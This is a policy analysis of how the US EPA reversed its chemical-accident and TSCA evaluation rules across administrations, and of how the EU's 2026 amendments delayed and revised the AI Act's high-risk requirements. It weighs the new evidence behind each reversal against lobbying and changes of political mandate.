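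The court also held that the delay would have been arbitrary even if the Act had allowed it. The EPA said it needed time to reconsider the rule, but never explained why it couldn't keep the rule in force meanwhile, as agencies regularly do. It had set each deadline after taking comments on how long plants would need, and it gave no reason to think those deadlines were wrong. The industry had warned that the disclosure requirements would help terrorists, but the EPA admitted it had not concluded this itself.

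The judges also ruled that the arson finding did not justify the delay. The EPA had based the rule on many other accidents, including refinery fires in Washington State and California. Even if arson were a reason to rethink the measures for preventing accidents, the EPA could not use it to postpone the measures for helping firefighters, who need to know what is in a burning building even when the fire was set deliberately.

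The EPA said that the delay would spare companies substantial compliance costs, but also that the public would lose little because most deadlines were years away. The court replied that the agency "cannot have it both ways." If companies would have spent the 20 months preparing, the delay stopped work that would have made plants safer. The court also rejected the argument that a delay merely preserves the status quo. It compared the delay with the rule as adopted, under which companies would already have been preparing, rather than with having no rule. The same choice of baseline matters for any law that a government postpones before it takes effect, as the European Union and Colorado did with their AI laws.

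Earthjustice's *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule* counts more than 58 major incidents during the delay, including an April 2018 refinery fire in Wisconsin that led to an evacuation for miles around. This count is weak evidence of the harm the delay caused, because most of the requirements would not have applied until 2021. The coordination requirements would have been in force for six weeks when the Wisconsin refinery burned, but the count alone does not show whether they would have helped.

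### Why good reasons don't reveal a motive

The EPA lost because it gave poor reasons for the delay, and the judges never asked whether it had acted to please the industry. A well-meaning agency in a hurry could also have lost, while one that had given in to lobbyists might have won if it had good lawyers and two years to prepare a convincing explanation. Failing the test is still some evidence that an agency wasn't learning, because officials who had found a fault in the rule could have named it. But failure doesn't help show whether the agency yielded to industry or responded to a change of mandate.

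The Supreme Court was fairly explicit in *Fox* that it was not interested in motives. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a part of his opinion that three other justices joined, accepted that political pressure from Congress had spurred the FCC's change of policy, and saw nothing wrong with that. The Court makes an exception when officials have plainly made up their reasons. In 2019 it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that officials had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in that case that judges may not overturn a decision just because an administration's priorities prompted it.

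The court's reading of the Clean Air Act is even less useful for judging an agency's motives, because an agency with excellent evidence that a rule was faulty could still have delayed it by only three months.

### The rollback, the 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal

The court left the EPA free to change the substance of the rule, which the agency had already proposed to do. In August 2018 a group of states objected in the State of New Jersey's *RPM Comments* (2018) that the proposed rollback contradicted the EPA's own findings. The EPA adopted the rollback anyway in December 2019, dropping most of the new prevention requirements before plants had to comply with them.

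This time the EPA had a new analysis, which compared accident rates in places that already had similar requirements, mainly New Jersey, with the national rate and found them no lower. The agency concluded that requiring plants to study safer technologies probably wouldn't reduce accidents nationally. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency rejected that comparison in 2022, under President Biden, because it decided that New Jersey's zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries were too few to support a conclusion.

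That criticism is correct. Suppose that, at the national rate, New Jersey's plants would have had five accidents in five years, but they had only two. If the state's program made no difference, chance alone would still produce two or fewer about 12% of the time, so a real effect of that size would be hard to detect. But the criticism only removes the evidence that the requirement was useless, and doesn't show that the requirement works. For that, the EPA relied on case studies, the views of the Chemical Safety Board and other researchers, and its own technical judgement.

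The 2024 rule restored much of the 2017 rule and went further. About 660 refineries and chemical plants would have to study safer measures and also adopt at least one, if practicable. These were plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries using highly toxic hydrogen fluoride in one process, and plants that had recently had an accident. The EPA set the main deadline for May 2027.

In March 2025, after President Trump returned to office, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and it published a proposal on February 24, 2026. The proposal would no longer require companies to adopt safer measures, and would require them to study such measures only for newly built processes. It would either drop the outside audits or require them only after two accidents in five years. The public could still search for hazardous plants by county, but no longer on a map. The EPA estimates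 that companies would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. On August 7, 2026, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later that year.

Industry groups, states and environmental groups have challenged each new version in court. Most of those lawsuits are pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). The courts have therefore ruled on the delay but have said much less about whether any version of the rule was well reasoned.

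#### The evidence for the 2026 proposal

The EPA's main new evidence is that reported accidents at the plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of plants also fell, but the rate still dropped from about 12 to about 7 accidents per 1,000 plants. This improvement supports the view that most plants were managing their risks under the older rules. However, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both figures can be right if accidents became rarer but more harmful, or if the counts cover different plants and years.

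The falling accident count can't show how well the 2024 requirements work, because it ends in 2023, before the EPA adopted them. No data could yet show that they reduce accidents, since plants don't have to meet the main ones until 2027. The EPA nevertheless argues that recent data have not shown a decline in accidents as a result of the new requirements.

Some of the EPA's figures suggest that the 2024 rule was aimed at the right plants, although the agency stresses that most accidents with effects beyond the plant's fence happened at plants outside the group that would have to adopt safer measures. The 662 plants in that group were about 6% of all registered plants but had 27% of such accidents, so a plant in the group was roughly six times as likely to have one as a plant outside it. Part of that gap is circular, because a recent accident was one of the criteria for including a plant in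 the group.

The cost argument is more convincing. Adopting safer measures would cost the affected plants about $169 million a year, while accidents at those plants caused about $278 million a year in measured damage. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% if the cost of the required studies is included. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. But the figures published in 2016 already implied a similar problem, with a break-even point of 48% for the whole rule. The agency reports only one plain arithmetical mistake in the 2024 analysis, and correcting it weakens the cost argument. Under one of its two methods of discounting future costs, the agency had put the yearly cost of adopting safer measures at $205 million instead of $167 million.

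Under the proposal, companies would still have to report accidents, so future officials could see whether the number rises. But companies would no longer have to explain in their risk plans why they declined certain safety recommendations, such as those on backup power and natural hazards. Those explanations might have helped show whether companies had rejected measures that would have prevented later accidents, and dropping them would save all the plants together only about $130,000 a year.

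### Which uses of a chemical count

In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act with broad support from both parties. The EPA must now evaluate chemicals already on the market and decide, without considering costs, whether each poses an "unreasonable risk" under its "conditions of use." It must then regulate those that do. The amendments also required the EPA to adopt a rule, which lawyers call the *framework rule*, on how to carry out these evaluations.

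Whether a chemical seems safe can depend on which uses the EPA includes. In an invented example, people can safely take in 10 units of a solvent a day, and a worker gets 4 from glue, 4 from a cleaning product and 4 from old paint at home. Each use looks safe by itself, but together they give the worker 12 units, which is over the limit. If the EPA leaves out the old paint, it counts only 8 units and the solvent seems safe. But if the EPA has to study every use of every chemical, it will spend much of its time on uses that hardly expose anyone.

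The EPA's January 2017 draft, from the end of the Obama administration, would have covered all known, intended and reasonably foreseen uses of a chemical. In the final rule that summer, the agency said it could leave out some uses, and it excluded *legacy uses*, where a product is still in place but nobody sells the chemical for that purpose any more, such as asbestos insulation in old buildings. It would also judge risk separately for each use.

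Several groups sued, and in November 2019 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that excluding legacy uses contradicted the statute. The court rejected the complaint about excluding current uses, but only because it read the rule as not allowing the EPA to exclude them. It declined to decide whether the EPA could judge risk use by use, because it was not yet clear how the agency would apply that approach.

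In 2024 the EPA changed the rule again. Under its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), the agency would include all uses and make a single decision about each chemical as a whole. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2024) lists the agency's reasons as the text of the statute, court rulings and experience with the evaluations. By then the EPA had completed its first ten evaluations under the amended law, so it had experience to learn from, and the 2019 ruling required it to include legacy uses. But the January 2017 draft already proposed covering every use, before the EPA had completed any of those evaluations, so the idea can't have come from that experience.

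In September 2025 the EPA proposed to abandon the "whole chemical" approach. According to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026), the change would again let the agency leave out some uses, as well as exposures unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. The EPA planned to issue the final version in April 2026.

The EPA's workload is a real argument for this change. Congress gave the agency about three years for each evaluation, and the agency has missed many of those deadlines. It is under a court order to finish ten evaluations by December 31, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). These delays are evidence from practice, and they support a rule that lets officials skip trivial uses. They are a weaker reason to give up the single decision about each chemical, because one decision need not take longer than a series of decisions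 about the chemical's uses.

### What a staff move proves

Around the start of May 2017, Nancy Beck left a senior job at the American Chemistry Council to become deputy head of the EPA's chemicals office. The EPA completed the framework rule less than two months later. The council had asked for the EPA to have more freedom to choose which uses to evaluate, and for binding definitions of scientific terms such as "best available science." The final rule included both. In October 2017, The New York Times reported that Beck had pressed for changes to the rule and that some career staff had objected.

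This evidence is much stronger than the usual evidence about the revolving door, because Beck worked on this particular rule, the draft changed after she arrived, and colleagues without her industry ties disagreed with her. It shows that someone who had recently represented the industry had the opportunity and authority to help change the rule in its favour, and apparently did. The court ruled in 2019 that one of the changes broke the law. Carpenter suggests using enacted statutes as a benchmark for the public interest, and by that benchmark the change moved policy away from the public interest.

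It is weaker evidence of why the rule changed. Before she worked for the association, Beck had spent about a decade at OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules. She may have held the same views there, in which case the association hired her because she agreed with it. The Trump administration, which appointed her, wanted less regulation of business, so another appointee might have made similar changes. Showing capture would also require evidence that the industry sought her appointment or directed her work, not just that it liked the results.

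Her return to the EPA in 2025 doesn't settle the question. The agency narrowed its method in both periods when she worked there and broadened it in between. But Trump was president both times and Biden in between, so her presence can't be separated from the change of government. An appointee from industry in a Democratic administration, or a Republican appointee without industry ties, would be a better test.

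Defenders of such appointments say that the EPA needs staff who understand how companies make and use chemicals, and that most people with this knowledge gained it in industry. That is a fair point, particularly for 2017, when the agency had a year to build a new system for evaluating thousands of chemicals. But it is a better reason to hire industry scientists than to let one help decide a rule on which her former employer had just lobbied. The EPA could have asked her to explain the industry's practices to the officials deciding the rule.

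The January 2017 draft also had faults. It could have committed the EPA to studying trivial uses against a three-year deadline, and the statute's reference to uses the agency "expects to consider" suggests that Congress intended to leave it some choice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* argues that the later whole-chemical approach overstates risk and leaves out practices that reduce it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the EPA's 2024 restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride and its finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) says that the judges found the agency's analysis arbitrary and faulted the agency for dismissing information without good justification.

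That ruling is good evidence that the EPA handled one chemical badly, but weaker evidence against the 2017 draft, since an agency can assess a chemical carelessly whether it counts all its uses or only some. Neither Beck nor anyone else could have relied on the ruling in 2017. Other courts may see the approach differently. In August 2026, a group of states argued in the California Attorney General's *TCE Amicus Brief* (2026) that the EPA had been right to regulate another solvent, trichloroethylene, based on its risk as a whole.

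### What the EPA knew at each reversal

| Change | What was new | Limits of the new information |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rule delayed, 2017 | Investigators blamed arson for the West fire | Did not bear on emergency response or other accidents |
| Accident rule cut back, 2019 | A comparison with New Jersey and similar places | Too few accidents to detect an effect |
| Accident rule restored and extended, 2024 | More accident data, and the flaw in that comparison | No measurement of how well the requirements worked |
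| Accident rule cut back again, proposed 2026 | Accident counts up to 2023 | All from before the 2024 rule |
| Chemical framework narrowed, 2017 | Comments on the draft | No evaluation completed under the new method |
| Chemical framework broadened, 2024 | Ten evaluations and the 2019 ruling | The ruling did not require a single decision per chemical |
| Chemical framework narrowed again, proposed 2025 | More missed deadlines | Explains skipping minor uses better than the rest |

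The EPA could usually cite something new, but seldom enough to explain why it reversed itself. The direction of its changes always matched the president's party. That could be a coincidence. If new evidence were equally likely to favour stricter or looser rules, a single rule would follow the party through three changes of president one time in eight. The second rule makes coincidence only a little less likely, because the same appointees oversaw both.

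The government's own account of its reasons is better evidence. In its official entry for the 2026 accident proposal, the Office of Management and Budget traces the 2017, 2024 and 2026 changes to presidents' executive orders and describes the latest as a way to "address the administration's priorities." The EPA acknowledges that its reasoning resembles what it used in 2019. A change of mandate explains why the rules became stricter under Democrats and looser under Republicans. But the same pattern would appear if industry had influence over only one party, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart without evidence of what the industry asked for and was refused.

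The EPA says it wants to finish revising the accident rule before companies have to comply with the 2024 requirements. If it does, it will have told existing plants to study safer technologies two times, and both times withdrawn the instruction before any deadline arrived. The next administration would then have to decide whether to try a third time, still without data on whether such studies prevent accidents.

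## The European Union's 2026 changes to its AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed the largest part of it in July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied. Its main reason was that companies would have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how were finished. That is easier to check than most of the reasons the EPA gave for reversing its chemical rules. But the amending law also changed duties that have little to do with standards, and the European Commission had proposed the law without an impact assessment while technology companies were lobbying hard for looser rules.

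### High-risk systems and the standards they need

The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and puts most of its requirements on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because people use them for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers or examining asylum claims. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that is already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

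A company that puts a high-risk system on the market, which the Act calls a *provider*, has to identify and reduce the system's risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works and make it keep logs. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider has to show that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider checks this itself, but for many products an independent certification body, or *notified body*, has to confirm it. The organisation that uses the system, the *deployer*, also has duties. For example, an employer must tell workers that it is using a high-risk system on them.

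The Act leaves details such as how accurate software for ranking job applicants has to be to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A provider can also comply without a standard, but then it has to guess what will satisfy the authorities, and it may learn that it guessed wrong only after spending the money. Missing standards therefore make compliance riskier and more expensive.

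### Late standards and a quick amendment

The European Commission had asked the standards bodies in 2023 to finish by April 2025, and they missed that date. National governments had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act by August 2025, and many were late too. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal to amend the Act, lists these delays along with a lack of certification bodies, guidance and compliance tools. An *omnibus* is a bill that amends several laws at once.

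The Commission's three consultations in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, and its call for evidence from September 16 to October 14 drew 513. All four also covered other digital laws, so these totals are a poor guide to how many people commented on the AI Act. The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 36 days after the call closed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that most respondents to the call strongly supported simpler rules. Several business groups wanted later dates for the high-risk rules, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for a delay. Small firms asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

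The Council agreed its position on March 13, 2026. Two committees of the Parliament adopted theirs five days later, by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but a disagreement about products covered by other EU safety laws delayed them, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They reached a deal in May. The law firm COBALT notes that the new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27. That was 250 days after the Commission proposed it.

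### A delay that fits part of the fault

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. In its text, lawmakers argue that delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities would have raised costs so much that keeping the original schedule was no longer justified.

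This was a documented fault that arose after the Act's adoption, so there is a good case for calling the delay an adaptive revision. But what officials learned was about the timetable. They could not have learned whether the high-risk rules work, because nobody had yet applied them.

Some bodies with no obvious stake in looser rules agreed with the Commission. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, supported tying the dates to when standards become available. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing problems in implementing the Act but opposed several other changes.

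The officials who cited the lack of preparation had helped to cause it. National governments, which vote in the Council, had been slow to name their authorities, and the Commission was responsible for much of the missing guidance. That doesn't make the delay dishonest, but governments have less reason to prepare for a law if they can postpone it by failing to prepare. Company employees also sit on the committees that write the standards. It would matter if they had slowed the work, just as it mattered in *State Farm* that carmakers had chosen the detachable belts, but even the campaign groups that published the most detailed criticism of the lobbying do not allege that they did.

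#### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for Annex III systems until six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and the rules for products until 12 months after. Even if the tools were never ready, the rules would apply on the two dates now in the law. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked for at least 12 months after standards were published. The table compares the three versions for Annex III systems, using invented dates for when the standards are ready.

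| Standards ready | Commission's proposal | DigitalEurope's request | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | December 2, 2027 |
| June 1, 2027 | December 1, 2027 | June 1, 2028 | December 2, 2027 |
| June 1, 2028 | December 2, 2027 | June 1, 2029 | December 2, 2027 |

The fixed date is never earlier than the date under the Commission's version, and it can be several months later. The delay also no longer depends on whether the standards are ready, since the rules will not apply until December 2027 even if the standards are finished sooner. But companies can plan for a known date, and nobody can lobby the Commission over when to declare the standards ready. If the standards are very late, the fixed date is also much stricter than what DigitalEurope wanted.

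CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for the two dates that lawmakers chose. That match doesn't show that lawmakers yielded to the association, because they could have taken both dates from the Commission's proposal, which already included them as the latest possible ones.

#### What the delay covers

The law postpones some duties that don't depend on technical standards, such as an employer's duty to tell workers that software is assessing them. The reasoning of the American court that rejected the EPA's 2017 delay implies that a problem with some duties doesn't justify postponing others. Lawmakers could reply that guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late, so some employers would not have known whether they had to tell workers.

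The delay will also have a permanent effect, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless the provider later changes its design significantly. The new law clarifies that selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same model. A vendor that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into compliance. The original Act already contained this exemption, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. How much that matters will depend on how often they change their systems and which changes regulators consider significant.

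### The other changes

Parliament and the Council rewrote much of the rest of the proposal and added two subjects that it had not covered.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Governments encourage it; no general duty on companies | Companies must support it, but to no set level |
| Systems that providers deem not high-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
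| Mid-sized firms | Some of the relief that small firms get | Much the same, including lower maximum fines |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Any AI system, where necessary | Any AI system, where strictly necessary |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From February 2, 2027 | From December 2, 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to the machinery law |
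| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No new ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

#### AI literacy

The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, so it was one of the few parts of the Act that officials had seen in operation. Companies had to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI had a "sufficient" understanding of it. The Commission rightly complained that this obligation was unspecified. The final law partly fixes this by requiring the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

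Removing any required level of AI literacy goes further than clarifying the duty. Lawmakers justify the change by what companies told them about the burden, particularly on smaller firms, but cite no evidence on whether the training had reduced mistakes or harm. The Commission proposed dropping the duty on companies altogether, but Parliament's committees wanted to keep a weaker version, and the final law does so.

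#### Registration

A provider can decide that its Annex III system isn't high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act required the provider to document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Consumer groups, doctors and the data protection authorities objected, and the Economic and Social Committee wanted providers to register these decisions or notify authorities where necessary.

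The Commission made its proposal before the duty had applied to anyone, so no experience supported it. The final law keeps the entry but removes the list of countries where the provider sells the system and the short summary of why the provider thinks the system isn't high-risk. Authorities can still demand the full assessment. The public will be able to see that a company has exempted its hiring software and which legal exception it relies on, but not the company's reasons.

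#### Mid-sized firms

The Act already gave small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but a firm lost this relief as soon as it outgrew the definition. The new law extends much of the relief to *small mid-caps*, which have fewer than 750 employees and meet a limit on turnover or assets. For most breaches, the maximum fine for large firms is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small mid-caps will now face the lower of the two. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. The lower maximum doesn't apply to banned practices.

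Anyone reading the text could see the sudden loss of relief from the start, so correcting it didn't require new evidence. The largest technology companies gain nothing from the change, so their lobbying is a less likely explanation for it. The main objection is that a company with 600 employees can sell software that assesses millions of people, and simpler documentation or a smaller fine doesn't reduce the harm that software could do.

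#### Sensitive data

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending software rejects good applicants from an ethnic minority more often than other good applicants. It can't compare rejection rates without data on ethnicity, which EU law usually forbids it from processing. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, but not for deployers such as the bank or for providers of other systems. Lawmakers point out that bias can arise in those cases too. Like the problem with mid-sized firms, this gap was visible in the original text.

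The Commission's proposal would have filled the gap and also loosened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The gap was no reason to loosen the test. The Council restored the strict wording, as the data protection authorities and a European doctors' organisation had urged. Companies must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, must not share the personal data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law allows these additional companies to look for bias but doesn't require it, so its benefit depends on how many choose to do so.

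#### Machinery

In March 2026 several business organisations asked lawmakers to leave AI in products to the safety laws that already cover those products. Lawmakers agreed only for machinery. For other products, they told the Commission to identify duplicated requirements by August 2027 and allow relief from them where that would not reduce protection. The Commission must also write AI requirements into the machinery law so that they apply by August 2028.

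The European Parliament and Council of the EU say that applying both laws to machines "might lead to overlaps." This was a forecast, since the new machinery law does not apply until January 2027. The forecast may well prove right, but the industry had asked for the change, the Commission had not proposed it, and no public study had compared it with the alternatives. Officials probably had less evidence from practice for this change than for any other in the final law.

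#### Sexual deepfakes and abuse material

From December 2, 2026, the amended Act bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to produce such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the system produce it without much technical effort and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Anyone who uses a system to produce such material also breaks the law.

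To justify the bans, lawmakers cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption, which is new evidence of a gap. They also cite the Act's review clause, which requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The bans show that the same process could make rules stricter, but they are weak evidence against industry influence because few established companies would openly defend such apps.

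### Where the savings come from

Niestadt reports the European Commission's estimate that its amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Ending companies' duty on AI literacy accounts for €222.75 million of this, or 52%. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and relief for mid-sized firms would save €2.5 million. If these figures add up to the total, all the other amendments together, including the end of registration, would save about €250,000. The Commission's proposal gives a slightly different total, €297.2 million to €433.2 million, which would leave about €4 million for the other amendments.

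The Commission's proposal to drop registration would have removed a means of public scrutiny while saving very little money across the whole EU, by either estimate. The EPA had similarly proposed to drop companies' explanations of the safety measures they declined.

The estimate is also a poor guide to the final law, since companies still have a duty on AI literacy. It counts what companies would save but not what the public might lose. In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, calls the estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided." That is fair at least for the delay, because if the high-risk rules prevent any harm, postponing them allows some of that harm, which the estimate leaves out.

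### What the lobby papers show

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, compares the Commission's proposals with papers that companies and trade associations had written. Five of its eight subjects concern data protection and privacy law. The Commission had proposed those changes in a separate bill, and none of them is in Regulation 2026/1744.

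Some of the closest matches are among those five. DigitalEurope wanted the law to say that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for recipients who can't reasonably identify the people, and the Commission proposed something very similar. Google and Microsoft suggested moving the rules on website cookies into general data protection law, and the Commission proposed moving part of them there. On automated decisions, the campaign groups themselves think insurers' lobbying mattered more than technology companies' lobbying. None of this bears directly on the AI Act, although the Commission prepared both bills at the same time.

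The three remaining subjects are registration, the delay and sensitive data. In each, the Commission's proposal resembles an industry request:

- Dot Europe, an association of online companies, asked for the same exemption from registration that the Commission proposed. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether.
- CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least 12 months after standards or guidance were available. The Commission proposed six months for Annex III systems and 12 for products, with a final date for each.
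- Google and another trade association asked to extend the exception for sensitive data to all AI systems. The Commission did so and also loosened the test.

These matches are in ideas rather than unusual wording, and even matching text can't show why officials adopted it. Anyone who thought about the late standards would have considered a delay. The plan to drop the registration duty is the best evidence in the comparison that lobbying influenced the proposal. The Commission had no experience with the duty, expected to save very little by dropping it, and proposed what an industry association had requested. A general drive to cut paperwork could also explain this.

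The evidence is weaker for the final law, which came after the campaign groups' comparison of January 2026. Parliament and the Council restored the registration requirement and the strict test for sensitive data. The comparison also provides little information about requests that failed. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act, but the EU didn't. CCIA Europe wanted providers of existing systems to have a year to start marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers gave them four months. The rules for general-purpose models, which bind the largest AI developers directly, kept their original dates. Lawmakers also gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies that build systems on their own models, though such companies may prefer one supervisor to 27 national ones.

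Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also report that the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million. This spending covered every digital law, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act. The groups accuse the Trump administration of pressing for the delay as well. If that pressure worked, the EU yielded partly to another government, and comparing lobby papers could not measure how much.

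### Was there really nothing to assess?

The Commission said it had not prepared an impact assessment because its amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. Parliament and the Council then contradicted this by choosing different options on the dates, AI literacy, registration and sensitive data. Niestadt notes that, under the Commission's own guidelines, it should prepare an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternatives.

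The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, sets out the Commission's reasoning, the expected savings and what people said in the consultations. It acknowledges that stakeholders often wanted clearer guidance more than different rules. This supports the delay, since the guidance wasn't ready, but casts doubt on whether the literacy and registration duties needed new legislation.

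The missing assessment may have a more innocent explanation, which is time pressure. A full study might have taken until after August 2026, when the rules were due to apply. But the EU could have passed a short law to change the dates and studied the other amendments separately. It did much the same in 2025, when it first postponed its rules on corporate sustainability and then negotiated their content.

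#### The Ombudsman's findings on other laws

Six days after the AI proposal came out, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published her findings on three earlier fast-track proposals, none of which concerned AI. She concluded that the Commission's shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) records a complaint that the Commission published its evidence for one of the proposals, a change to farm policy, seven months after the change became law.

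The European Ombudsman closed the three cases in June 2026. The Commission had agreed to record and explain its exceptions in future, and had listed circumstances that could make a proposal urgent, including the "political context." In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Ombudsman calls that phrase too vague and worries that urgent procedures could become the normal way of making EU law.

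The Ombudsman's finding about urgency does not directly apply to the AI amendments, because the Commission called them technical rather than urgent. She also doubts that a call for evidence is enough, because people have to respond before they know which options the Commission prefers, and the call that preceded the AI proposal had this weakness. The Commission also plans a category of "targeted" proposals that don't significantly change a law's objectives, and it may apply different requirements to them. The AI amendments might well have qualified, but the Ombudsman said it was too early to judge the planned category.

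Her cases also make the missing assessment weaker evidence that the Commission yielded to technology companies. It skipped the same step when farmers were protesting and when it wanted to act against people smugglers. If it does this for such different reasons, the omission is better evidence of how the Commission works than of who influenced it.

### The politics of simplification

Ursula von der Leyen began her second term as Commission president in December 2024 with a programme to make the EU economy more competitive. The heads of government called for simpler legislation in March, June and October 2025, and in October they specifically mentioned digital rules. The new programme and these demands help explain why the Commission went beyond the delay and looked for savings elsewhere in the Act.

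The mandate only partly justifies the changes. Von der Leyen also led the Commission when it proposed the Act in 2021, so this wasn't a new government undoing its opponents' work. Heads of government asked for simpler rules without weaker policy goals, but that request doesn't settle whether a public register is red tape or a safeguard. The Commission also presented its choices as technical corrections rather than defending them as political decisions. The amended text had better democratic support than the Commission's draft, because politicians had openly argued over those choices before a large majority in Parliament's committees backed it.

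### The medical-device deadline of 2023

The EU had postponed rules for a similar reason three years earlier. A 2017 law required manufacturers of medical devices to obtain new certificates, and most old ones would have expired by May 2024. Notified bodies couldn't process the applications in time, and hospitals risked losing devices they needed. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

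That extension had conditions. A manufacturer generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. It could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and it had to follow the new rules on monitoring devices and reporting serious incidents, which had applied since 2021. The EU postponed the step that depended on the missing capacity and kept other duties in force.

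The AI delay applies to every provider, prepared or not. Lawmakers could have limited the extra time to providers that had registered their systems or written a first risk assessment by a set date. Neither step requires a notified body, and a basic risk assessment doesn't require a finished standard. Such conditions are easier to justify for AI than they were for medical devices, because most of those devices had already passed a check under older rules. Many Annex III systems have never had an equivalent check, though data protection and anti-discrimination law apply to them.

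The precedent also partly supports the Commission, because it shows that the EU postpones deadlines when certification bodies aren't ready, even if large technology companies have little at stake. Medical-device makers lobbied for their extension too, but the certification backlog was real, and few people would say that lobbying alone explains the extension.

### Too little change, and too little time to learn

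Many companies thought the changes did not go far enough. Telecoms associations wanted a full year between the standards being ready and the rules applying. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that its members needed both standards and official guidance before the rules applied, but the final law guarantees neither. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, small firms will face the same problem that justified the delay, and they are the least able to pay for legal advice.

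Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks the Commission's process for developing guidelines on the Act is too slow and favours established companies. If he is right, delay and uncertainty can protect large firms from smaller competitors, and clear standards would do more for competition than another postponement.

The European doctors' organisation warned of the opposite danger, that a revision of the medical-device law might make the AI Act's high-risk safeguards inapplicable to AI in medical devices. Those rules could then disappear for some products before they ever applied.

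Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but did not change that date. The first evaluation can therefore draw on at most 20 months of experience with Annex III systems instead of 36, and 12 months with AI in products instead of 24. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but since the rules that define those systems don't yet apply, few if any reports are likely before December 2027. Lawmakers could have required simple incident reports during the delay, which would have shown whether it was doing harm.

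The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws, and plans to propose further adjustments in the second half of its term, which runs until 2029. It could therefore propose amending the high-risk rules again without waiting for the evaluation, and before anyone has had to follow them.

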